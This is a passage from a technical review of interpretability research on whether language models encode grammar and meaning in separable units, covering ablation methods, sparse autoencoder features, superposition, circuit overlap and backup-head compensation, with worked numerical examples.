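One feature in Pythia-70m helps subject-verb agreement in some positions and harms it in others. In a sentence that begins "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be singular to agree with "mother", while a later verb should be plural to agree with "boys". The model copies a plural feature onto every word of the clause between "boys" and its verb, and this feature also pushes the clause's own verb towards the plural. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed it from the last word of such prompts, the model's preference for the correct singular verb rose. The same ablation should harm the later agreement with "boys", and an average over both positions might show no effect.

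They also found a feature that strongly promoted plural verbs when they added it to sentences like "The men that the dog sees". In normal use, however, its value depended on the noun inside the clause ("dog") and not the subject ("men"), so the model wasn't using it to make the main verb agree with its subject. Steering can show that a feature is able to affect grammar, but not that the model relies on it.

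### Subtracting a structure or a meaning

Researchers can also remove the part of a sentence's vector that is common to sentences with the same structure or meaning. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) did this in the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. They measured the similarity between the model's internal vectors but did not test its generated text.

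"We must carefully observe the rules" has the same sequence of parts of speech as "We can barely see the stars" and "She will kindly assist the newcomers". Averaging the vectors of many such sentences should keep their common structure and blur their different meanings. To get an average for the meaning, the researchers translated the original sentence into six languages and averaged the vectors of the translations. They then removed either the structure or the meaning from the sentence's vector by projecting out the direction of the corresponding average. They chose projection over subtraction because subtracting the same vector from two sentence vectors that barely contain it makes them look more alike.

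The similarity measure compares two matched lists, for example about 2,000 sentences and their paraphrases. For each sentence, it finds the nearest neighbour in one list and checks how close the matching neighbour is in the other:

similarity = 1 − (average rank in list B + average rank in list A) / N

With 2,000 sentences and an average rank of 300 in both directions, the similarity is 1 − 600/2,000 = 0.7, compared with about 0 for unrelated lists.

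Sentences with the same structure had a similarity above 0.7 in every layer. Removing their meanings changed this similarity only slightly, about as much as removing the meanings of unrelated sentences. Removing structure clearly lowered the similarity between paraphrases, most of all in the middle layers. It lowered the similarity more than removing an unrelated structure did, but less than removing the paraphrases' meaning.

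Acevedo and colleagues explain the asymmetry as follows. Removing a sentence's meaning still leaves its grammatical structure, but removing its structure may also remove information that helps determine its meaning, such as where each noun stands relative to the verb. This is plausible, since "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer" mean different things but differ only in word order.

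Another, simpler possibility is that the average for a "structure" also contains some meaning, because the part-of-speech labels distinguish singular from plural nouns and past from present verbs. A paraphrase normally keeps number and tense, so removing them would make paraphrases less alike.

The researchers also used different kinds of vector for the two halves of the comparison. For structure, they joined the vectors of the last few tokens end to end, which preserves word order, but for meaning they averaged them, which loses it. Each method gives the stronger signal for its purpose, but the difference between them could explain some of the asymmetry.

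The asymmetry disappears in a second test, which supports that suspicion. A classifier had to identify a sentence's structure from 96 possibilities, and a search succeeded if the right paraphrase was among the three closest matches. The table gives the success rates in DeepSeek-V3, each from the best layer.

| Removed from the sentence | Structure identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
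| Its meaning | 85% | 66% |
| Its structure | 10% | 90% |
| An unrelated meaning | 85% | 83% |
| An unrelated structure | 81% | 85% |

Removing structure made paraphrases slightly easier to find, including in Qwen2-7b (from 91% to 92%) and Gemma3-12b (from 55% to 64%). This makes sense because the researchers had asked for paraphrases with a different structure, so structural information only made them harder to find. Using the best layer's result may hide some harm in the middle layers, but only one of the two measures now supports the claim that meaning depends on structure more than structure depends on meaning.

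These scores form a clean cross-over, but the fall from 85% to 10% probably exaggerates how completely the structure was removed. To remove a sentence's structure, the researchers must know which of the 96 structures it has, and they remove only that structure's direction. A classifier that selects the best match will then choose a different structure, because almost nothing is left along the correct direction. The control removes an unrelated structure, which does not put the right answer at this disadvantage, so it can't reveal the problem.

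A fairer ablation would remove the directions for all 96 structures from every sentence. Free text would require something like this anyway, since nobody knows a sentence's structure or has its translations before the model has written it.

The averages for structure and meaning point in largely different directions, with a cosine of about 0.1 after the researchers removed what all the sentences share. But together they account for at most about 40% of the squared length of a sentence's vector in the middle layers, and the rest could hold more grammar, more meaning or neither.

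### Changing the content of an answer

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, measured next-word probabilities and also had Gemma 2 2B write short answers. To find groups of SAE features that are active together, they took the five strongest features at every token in each layer and linked features in neighbouring layers whose values had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt. They dropped any feature active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text. They then chose some of the resulting groups by hand to represent a country, a word or a type of question.

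Given a prompt for the capital of China, the intact model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. With the "China" group ablated, the most probable answers were capitals of other countries: "Madrid" (39%), "Warsaw" (10%) and "Rome" (9.5%). With the "capital" group ablated, the most probable word was "the" (12%), followed by "China".

To change an answer to a particular alternative, the researchers ablated one group of features and amplified another. For instance, ablating "China" and amplifying "Nigeria" should change the answer about China's capital to "Abuja". In questions about countries, swapping the country worked 96% of the time, and swapping the type of question worked 93% of the time. Both rates fell to 83% when the researchers swapped single features instead of whole groups.

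These are selective changes in meaning, but a one-word answer leaves little room for grammatical errors. The researchers would have to let the model write whole sentences about the wrong country to check whether its grammar was intact.

Deng and colleagues came closest to testing grammar with a set of questions about verbs, including their past tense. When they ablated "understand" and amplified "break" in a prompt that asked for the past tense of "understand", the most probable answer was "broke". Such swaps succeeded 61% of the time, so the model often still gave a past tense after they changed the verb. When the prompt asked for something else, such as a synonym, amplifying the past-tense group never produced the past tense. Steering towards synonyms and antonyms also failed every time, so the failure was not specific to grammar. They suspect that attention heads carry these more general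 relations.

The 1% limit may also have contributed. Past-tense verbs and plural nouns are so common that a feature active on every one of either kind could easily exceed it. The method would then discard many grammatical features before the experiment began and keep features for countries and particular words.

In preliminary experiments, the researchers ablated densely active features, and the output became incoherent in both grammar and meaning. This might mean that grammar and meaning rely on the same features. But the researchers report neither numbers nor a variance-matched control, so the size of the disturbance alone could also explain the result.

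### Features for single words

The simplest features to test by ablation are those that respond to only one word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) subtracted such features one at a time and measured the change in the model's score for that word as the next token. The score fell significantly more than when they removed other features of similar strength in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and sparse autoencoder.

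The word's score fell by an average of 0.22 for function words and 0.06 for content nouns, which lowers the odds of the word by about 20% and 6%. This score is for the next token. If a feature is active when the model reads "the", the test measures how probable a second "the" would be straight afterwards, where a good text would not have one. The larger fall for function words therefore does not show that grammar depends more on single features than meaning does. The experiment shows that the features affect the output, but not that they are necessary for putting function words in the right places.

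The result also depends on the SAE. In Gemma-3-1B, the fall was significant in 9 of 26 layers with one SAE and in 18 of 25 with another. Cho and colleagues therefore recommend repeating an ablation whenever the SAE changes, even if the model stays the same. This advice applies equally to features for plurals or grammatical errors, where it is much harder to check that two SAEs have found the same feature.

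## Grammar and meaning in shared units

Premise 5 is that the model codes grammar and meaning in different units. The October 2026 lesion study counts against this, because searches for opposite aphasias repeatedly turned up the same attention heads. But "shared" and "distributed" can describe at least four different arrangements of units, and ablating a group of units can mislead researchers differently in each arrangement.

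| Arrangement | Invented example | What a group ablation may wrongly suggest |
|---|---|---|
| One unit serves several functions | A head copies both a noun's number and a person's name | The head serves agreement only, if no test covers names |
| One function is spread over many units | A hundred neurons each add a little to the plural verb | The ten ablated neurons have no role in agreement, because accuracy barely falls |
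| Feature directions overlap | The "plural" direction is close to the "crowd" direction | The plural feature carries the idea of a crowd, because removing it weakens both |
| The model has duplicate copies | Two heads each carry the full plural signal | Neither head matters, because ablating either one changes nothing |

Ablating units together helps to distinguish spread functions from duplicates. If two heads share the work, ablating either might cost 10 points of accuracy and ablating both might cost 20. If they are duplicates, ablating either costs nothing and ablating both costs 20. (Duplicates in this sense are always active, unlike backup units that become active only after damage.)

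Duplicated information can also produce a false dissociation. Suppose one group of units carries both grammatical number and the topic of the text, and a second group also carries the topic. Ablating the first group would harm grammar but leave meaning intact, even though every unit in it contributed to both.

### Superposition and overlapping directions

Directions overlap because of superposition, in which a model stores more features than its vectors have dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Few features are active at once, so the model can usually tolerate the small errors from the overlaps.

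Polysemanticity is the tendency of a single neuron to respond to several unrelated things. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition is only one possible cause of it, although people often confuse the two. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with the grammatical feature "plural" along (0.71, 0.71) and the semantic feature "animal" along (0.71, −0.71). The features are at right angles, so there is no superposition, but both neurons respond to both features. Setting one neuron to zero would therefore damage both features, while projecting out the plural direction would leave "animal" intact.

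When directions do overlap, the result depends on how the researcher removes them. Let s be a direction of length one for a syntactic feature and m one for a feature of meaning, with s·m = 0.6, and let the residual stream at some token be

h = 3s + 4m

A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of h with the feature's direction. The overlap inflates both readings. The reading along m, for example, is 4 + 3 × 0.6 = 5.8.

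| Vector | Reading along s | Reading along m |
|---|---|---|
| Intact: 3s + 4m | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| After projecting out s: −2.4s + 4m | 0 | 2.56 |
| After subtracting 3s: 4m | 2.4 | 4 |

Projection removes 5.4s, although the syntactic feature contributed only 3s. This cuts the reading for meaning by more than half, which could look like a semantic deficit. Subtracting 3s removes exactly what the syntactic feature contributed, but the meaning feature still gives a reading of 2.4 along s. A probe along s would then falsely indicate that the syntactic feature is present, and a later layer that reads along s might still produce the right verb ending.

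The harm also depends on how later layers read the vector. A layer could read meaning along (m − 0.6s)/0.64, which is at right angles to s, and the reading would be 4 in all three rows. This is easy with only two features, but when there are more features than dimensions, there is generally no direction that picks out one feature and is at right angles to all the others.

Most overlaps are probably much smaller than 0.6, but they add up when a researcher removes a large group. In a space of 512 dimensions, projecting out 50 unrelated directions removes about 10% (50/512) of the squared length of a typical vector. The size of the group alone should therefore cause some loss of meaning, and projecting out 50 random directions would show roughly how much.

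### Why a group of syntactic features may be incomplete or impure

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to undo superposition by giving each property its own feature. But a group of "syntactic" SAE features can miss some of the grammar, which then remains after the group is removed, or can also encode some meaning, which is then lost.

In feature splitting, several narrow features replace one general feature. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B, in which some features promote a wide range of next tokens beginning with "b" and others promote only those beginning with "br". Grammatical features may split too. Solinsky and Pakhomov's separate features for plural people and plural objects look like an example, and ablating only one of them would leave many plurals untouched.

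In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's work. Suppose the vector for "dogs" is the sum of 2 times a plural direction and 3 times a perpendicular dog direction. If an SAE uses a separate feature for each direction, the activations sum to 5. If it uses a single "dogs" feature along the combined direction, the activation is √(2² + 3²), about 3.6. Training penalises a large sum, so the SAE may learn the combined feature and stop using the plural feature for this word. Ablating the plural feature would then leave "dogs" plural, and ablating the "dogs" feature would remove the dog meaning along with the plural. Hardy and Padó mention absorption as a possible reason why ablating their candidate error detectors also affected grammatical sentences.

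Other features are active so often that they are hard to assign to either group. Sun and colleagues studied these dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. Some researchers had suspected that they were flaws of SAE training. Sun and colleagues removed the space that the dense features span from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features, while an SAE trained after they instead removed an equal number of ordinary features still learned many. So the dense features seem to reflect something in the model.

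Many of these features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so each pair forms the two ends of one line. In one early-layer pair, one feature was active on words rich in meaning and the other on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in". This line separates words by grammatical class and also by how much meaning they carry. Putting one feature in the syntactic group and its partner in the semantic group would split a single line between the two groups.

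Another kind of dense feature seems to follow the topic without having a fixed meaning. One pair of these features distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs and used a language model to judge which of the two features the output resembled. For the 11 pairs with the strongest effects, the judgment was uncertain in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples provided for comparison came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A researcher who labels features from examples across many texts could easily leave these out of the semantic group. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of all dense features, so many would remain unsorted anyway.

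### Features that change between training runs

The groups also depend on the SAE's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features.

The problem was less severe in GPT-2. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their starting weights, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features recurred in nearly all of them, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. The smaller dictionary may explain part of the difference from Paulo and Belrose's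 result, though the models and layers also differed.

Grammatical features may be among the more reliable ones. Automatic descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases and syntactic roles, while those of unstable features tended to mention fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. The word "phrase" appeared in 32.0% of descriptions of stable features and 4.1% of descriptions of unstable ones. Removing stable features also harmed the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity.

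The unstable features differed between runs but spanned much the same space, so they are not just noise. For example, suppose one SAE learns four features along the axes of a four-dimensional space, and a second learns (½, ½, ½, ½) and three similar directions with two of the signs reversed. No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.5, so none of the features match, although both sets span the same space. Ablating two features from the first SAE would remove something different from ablating any two from the second.

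A researcher could avoid this by removing the whole shared space, but in GPT-2 the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, so the ablation would hardly be selective. Building the syntactic group from features that recur across runs would be more practical.

Training methods that make SAEs agree with one another call for some caution, because two SAEs that start from the same point can agree without either having found the model's own features. Archetypal SAEs, for example, restrict each feature's direction to mixtures of real data points, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes their apparent stability to the runs' shared starting points. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better agreement between SAEs with different starting weights, which is a fairer test.

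### Circuits for ten tasks

Researchers can compare whole circuits without labelling features. Hanna and colleagues did this for five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their formal tasks were subject-verb agreement, matching "she" or "he" to a noun, choosing between "never" and "ever", forming plurals of invented words ("one trult, two trults"), and naming a category ("Roses are a type of flower"). Their functional tasks were identifying who received an object, tracking which box an object is in, recalling an object's colour, choosing a year later than a given one, and naming a country's capital.

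For each task, Hanna and colleagues ranked the connections between heads, feed-forward layers, the input and the output. They kept the top connections and gave the rest their values from a contrasting prompt. They measured how much of the model's performance survived as

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

where m is the intact model's preference for the right answer, m_C is the preference with only the circuit intact, and m_∅ is the preference when every connection has its value from the contrasting prompt. If these are 0.80, 0.59 and −0.60, then F is 1.19/1.40, or 0.85. The circuit for a task was the smallest set of top-ranked connections for which F was at least 0.85. On average, it contained 0.71% of the model's connections for agreement and 3.00% for recalling colours.

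Hanna and colleagues then compared circuits by overlap and cross-task performance. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Cross-task performance is the value of F when one task's circuit performs another task.

| Circuits compared | Median overlap | Median cross-task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
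| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional task | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which circuit runs which task |

Formal circuits shared only slightly more connections with one another than with functional circuits. These overlaps are low but not negligible. If the circuits for agreement and colours were random sets of connections, their overlap would be below 0.01. Because they differ in size, their overlap could be at most 0.24, even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

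Some of the overlap comes from general-purpose parts of the model. Every circuit included all the model's feed-forward layers, and most of the connections common to all circuits ran from one feed-forward layer to another. Ablating every component in the agreement circuit would therefore disable all the feed-forward layers and ruin the model, so a selective ablation would have to cut individual connections. However, when Hanna and colleagues excluded the connections common to all tasks, the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. The functional tasks' use of language does not fully explain the overlap either, because circuits for arithmetic and for repeating random tokens still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal circuits.

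Cross-task performance shows a clearer division. Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, and all five formal tasks fell into one cluster. The division was sharper when they built the circuits from whole components or individual neurons instead of connections.

The two measures can give different results because overlap counts every connection equally. Suppose two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. If those 20 account for most of the performance on both tasks, each circuit will perform the other's task well. Two circuits could also share 80 connections, an overlap of 0.67, and still fail at each other's tasks because each lacks one connection the other task requires. Hanna and colleagues consider cross-task performance a valid measure because it gives more weight to important connections. It better predicts what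 an ablation would do, but with a median cross-task performance of 0.11, a formal circuit typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task.

None of this directly compares grammar with meaning. Tracking boxes and choosing years require memory and arithmetic as well as an understanding of words. Naming a category tests word meaning most directly, but it is one of the formal tasks. Its circuit grouped with those for tracking objects and people when Hanna and colleagues clustered by overlap, but with those for the grammatical tasks when they clustered by performance. The overlap result hints at a division between grammar and word meaning, while the performance result hints at shared mechanisms. Both results rely on a single task with an unusually large circuit, so they don't establish either conclusion.

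### Neurons with one main job

Several results from late 2026 suggest that individual neurons are much less mixed than researchers had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that many apparently mixed neurons started with one job and expanded from it. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

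The 90% figure depends on how broadly one defines a job and on whether one counts weak activations, as Cammarata acknowledges. Ablations in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), support the general picture. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model to zero at each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one function that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

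*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and it promoted "John" in both cases.

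If these results hold up, they would make group ablations easier to interpret. A researcher could read a neuron's description before adding the neuron to the syntactic group, and removing that neuron would seldom damage an unrelated concept. Neurons are also part of the model, so they don't change from one SAE training run to the next. But several neurons can write to overlapping directions in the residual stream, since a feed-forward layer normally has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. Setting a neuron to zero removes only its own contribution, like subtracting 3s in the geometric example, and leaves whatever other neurons add along the same direction.

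The results are much weaker evidence that grammar and meaning use different neurons, because grammar and meaning are related. Suppose a neuron only promotes the word "them". Without it, a model might write "I saw they", which is ungrammatical, or "I saw him", which is grammatical but refers to someone else. An audit would correctly count this neuron as having one function, but ablating it could still lower both the grammar and the meaning scores. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* makes the related point that a unit can have a single meaning by one criterion, such as having a short description, but not by another, such as playing a single causal role. The causal criterion matters most for an ablation test.

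A function can be spread over many neurons even when each neuron is clean. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to the Goodfire work, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs at each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These figures are for prediction in general, not grammar alone, but they suggest that a group of a few hundred "grammar neurons" in a large model may well be incomplete.

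A direct test of premise 5 would sort neurons into small groups with similar descriptions, ablate each group, and plot the drop in grammar score against the drop in meaning score. If the model encodes grammar and meaning separately, ablating most of the groups that matter should lower one score and barely affect the other. If it encodes them together, ablating many of the groups should lower both scores, even when every neuron in those groups has a single function.

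## Compensation by the remaining units

Later units compute with the output of earlier ones, so an ablation changes their input, and some of them then contribute more to the right answer than they did before. This contradicts premise 6, that the remaining units contribute the same after an ablation as before. The change happens within a single run of the model, without retraining. If the remaining units make up for part of the damage, the model's text shows only the rest.

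### Direct and total effects

A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Apart from a rescaling step at the end, the logit is a sum of contributions from all the units that write to the residual stream. A unit's direct effect is the part of this sum that comes straight from its own output. Its total effect is the fall in the logit when researchers ablate the unit and let all the later layers recompute. Compensation is the gap between them:

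compensation = direct effect − total effect

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

The gap between a unit's direct and total effects reflects both compensation and the normal use that later units make of its output. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of "are" directly, and a later neuron that reads the head's output adds another 3. If ablating the head removes these 4 points and a backup restores 2, the total effect is 2 and the gap is 1 − 2 = −1. This negative value gives no sign of compensation, although the backup restored half of the loss. The measure therefore works best for units near the end of a model, where few other units can use their output.

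Compensation can arise in at least two ways. In the first, the output is the larger of two units' values:

output = max(a, b)

If both values are 10, removing either unit leaves the output at 10, but removing both reduces it to 0. As with duplicate heads, testing the units one at a time would miss both.

In the second case, one unit adds 10 to the output and a later unit always subtracts 40% of what the first adds. The intact output is 10 − 4 = 6. Removing the first unit lowers it to 0, since the later unit then subtracts nothing. The total effect is 6 and the direct effect is 10, so the formula gives a compensation of 4, although the later unit still follows the same rule.

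A total effect of 6 is much less misleading than the total effect of zero found with a backup, where the ablated unit is a real cause even though removing it changes nothing. The 6 understates what the first unit writes, but it correctly measures how much the output depends on that unit.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) discovered backup heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*, while studying how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers ablated all three, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%. They found that eight other heads had taken over. Before the ablation, four of these closely resembled name movers, while the others behaved differently. One, for example, seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

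The model also has two negative heads, which lower the score of the name that the name movers promote. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to them. Without the name movers, the negative heads attend less to the correct name and so suppress it less. The backup heads attend more to it and promote it more, so one circuit seems to contain both kinds of compensation.

Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups came from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of whole attention layers with values from other prompts. A later attention layer often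 then contributed more, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less. For middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. For layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from the feed-forward layers.

Rushing and Nanda looked for compensation in ordinary text instead of selected prompts, ablating single heads in several families of models. It was common in later layers, but usually partial and noisy. For the same head, compensation could be negligible at one token and larger than the head's original contribution at another, where removing the head improved the prediction.

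They traced part of the compensation to the final rescaling step, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Rescaling offsets more than half of the loss, although no other unit has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. Zero ablation can change the length the most, and for one head it sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been increasing it.

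Another part of the compensation comes from neurons that erase earlier outputs, as in the example of the unit that always subtracts 40%. In Llama-7B, the single most helpful neuron offset at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the most helpful neurons varied from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

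### Ablations as doses

A single ablation cannot distinguish a backup that switches on from an opponent that relaxes, because it compares only two states of the model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore removed a unit's signal in steps. Their method needs minimal pairs of prompts. If the unit has the value a on the current prompt and a′ on its partner, m is the midpoint and Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the unit's value with v then gives a dose of

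λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

The dose is +1 when the unit keeps its own value, 0 when it is set to the midpoint and no longer separates the two prompts, and −1 when it takes its partner's value. In the earlier example, the unit's value is 9 after plural nouns and 7 after singular ones, so on a plural prompt m is 8 and Δ is −2.

| Replacement | New value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | +1 |
| Mean ablation | 8 | 0 |
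| Resampling from a singular text | 7 | −1 |
| Resampling from a plural text | 9 | +1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −8 |

Mean ablation is neutral here only because singular and plural texts were equally common in the sample used to compute the mean. If 80% of the texts were singular, the mean would be 7.4, which is a dose of −0.6 on plural prompts and +0.6 on singular ones. The model might then fail only on plural subjects, even though it uses the unit for both. The dose can also be large for pairs that the unit barely separates, because it is calculated by dividing by Δ, which is small for those pairs. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1.

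They tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons (the core) accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues changed the core's dose and measured the contribution E of later directions, meaning single neurons or other components with a fixed output direction. They had chosen these because their outputs raise or lower words to do with truth. Between doses of −1 and +1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

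E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal about the answer, and γ is how strongly the direction responds to the core. A direction with negative γ is called a counterweight because it opposes the core, and one with positive γ is called a relay because it passes the core's signal on. For one Gemma neuron, own was −0.195 and γ was −0.653. In the intact model, where the dose is 1, it contributed about −0.85, working against the right answer. Its contribution rose to −0.195 at a dose of 0 and +0.46 at −1. This rise would be recorded as compensation in an ablation study, but the neuron's contribution follows the same line, own + γ × dose, throughout.

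Of the 81 later directions, 68 met the study's criterion for following the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The criterion tests only whether γ differs from zero, not whether a straight line fits. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at +½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A slightly curved line predicted them better, though, and the response levelled off beyond −1. γ also tended to be larger in magnitude where a direction's input weights were better aligned with the core's output, which suggests that the coupling existed before any ablation.

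Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation occurs because the remaining units already opposed the ablated unit, and the ablation removes that opposition. They also tested GPT-2's name circuit, where seven of the ten later heads followed the law, all as counterweights. Those seven included five of the heads that Wang and colleagues had called backups. One of the negative heads had a γ of −0.89, seven times the magnitude of the next largest γ.

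Other measurements of this circuit partly support that reading. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the eight backup heads contributed 0.57 to the correct name before the name movers were removed and 1.68 afterwards, so they were already active in the intact model. Their contribution rose as more name movers were ablated. But Ahmad and colleagues changed the dose of only two of the three name movers, and they acknowledge that their results do not rule out units that become active only after an ablation.

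The evidence also covers only true-or-false verdicts at a single token and one name-identification circuit. Ahmad and colleagues call the name task syntactic, but "John gave a drink to John" is grammatical, so the task does not test grammar in the sense used here. They leave free text as an open question.

Premise 6 fails if the ablation activates backup units or weakens the effect of units that counteracted the ablated ones, because the remaining units' contributions change in both cases. How to correct the result depends on which change occurred.

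### False and hidden dissociations

Compensation can distort an ablation test because the test compares two losses, and the model may compensate for one much better than the other. Compensation would be fairly harmless if it reduced every loss by the same proportion. In the invented examples below, the measured loss is the contribution of the ablated units minus the compensation.

| | Grammar: contribution | Compensation | Measured loss | Meaning: contribution | Compensation | Measured loss |
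|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False dissociation | 30 | 5 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Hidden dissociation | 40 | 32 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The units in the top row contribute equally to grammar and meaning, but they look like grammar units because the model recovers most of the lost meaning after ablation. The units in the bottom row contribute four times as much to grammar as to meaning, but the measured losses in the two are equal.

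Compensation seems to depend on a unit's function, though nobody appears to have compared compensation for grammar with compensation for meaning. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that the model does not seem to compensate for heads that copy information from the previous token or heads that continue a repeated sequence.

Compensation depends on which units are missing, so matched random controls do not correct for it. Gong and colleagues searched GPT-2 for sets of three other heads whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers, but removing these sets did not reveal the backup heads. A random set can therefore match the target in size and damage but trigger quite different compensation.

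### Why single ablations miss backups

Researchers often ablate units one at a time and add the most harmful ones to a group. But the effects of single ablations need not add up to the effect of ablating the group. The difference for two units is their interaction:

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing a − effect of removing b

For max(a, b), removing either input alone changes nothing, but removing both changes the output by 10, so single ablations miss the whole effect. In GPT-2, removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate ablations.

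Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly silent backup can score the same as an irrelevant unit on any measure calculated for single units in the intact model. GPT-2's backups were not perfectly silent, but ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone was still a poor way to find them, with an AUC of 0.603 (0.5 is chance).

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in experiments that replace one component's activation with its value on another prompt. The measured effect also includes interactions with other components. In GPT-2's name circuit, these experiments either missed components whose importance depended on others or overstated their importance.

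Compensation affects several of the studies of damaged text. The search for aphasia-like lesions started from single-head ablations, most of which left Llama-2-13B-chat's story unchanged. Some of these heads may be backups, while others may have nothing to do with the story. The ranking of OLMoE's experts has the same weakness. A group built this way could leave out the units that keep the model's grammar intact after the ablation, and the researcher would underestimate the group's contribution.

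### Remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy is to ablate units together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they checked whether their 26-head circuit was complete, because it has about 67 million subsets. They found no serious gap when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. When they searched for the worst cases, however, they found subsets for which the effects of removal on the circuit and the full model differed by up to 87% of the model's original preference for the right name.

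Gong and colleagues' method needs much less computation if researchers already know the main units. They remove the main set, measure the effect of ablating each remaining head, and subtract the effect of ablating that head in the intact model. This takes two runs per head plus two shared runs, or 284 for the 141 heads outside GPT-2's main set. The difference includes all the interactions between the head and the main set, and ranking heads by it identified the backups with an AUC of 0.941. On other sets of heads, the ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method may therefore be less dependable when researchers don't already know which heads are backups.

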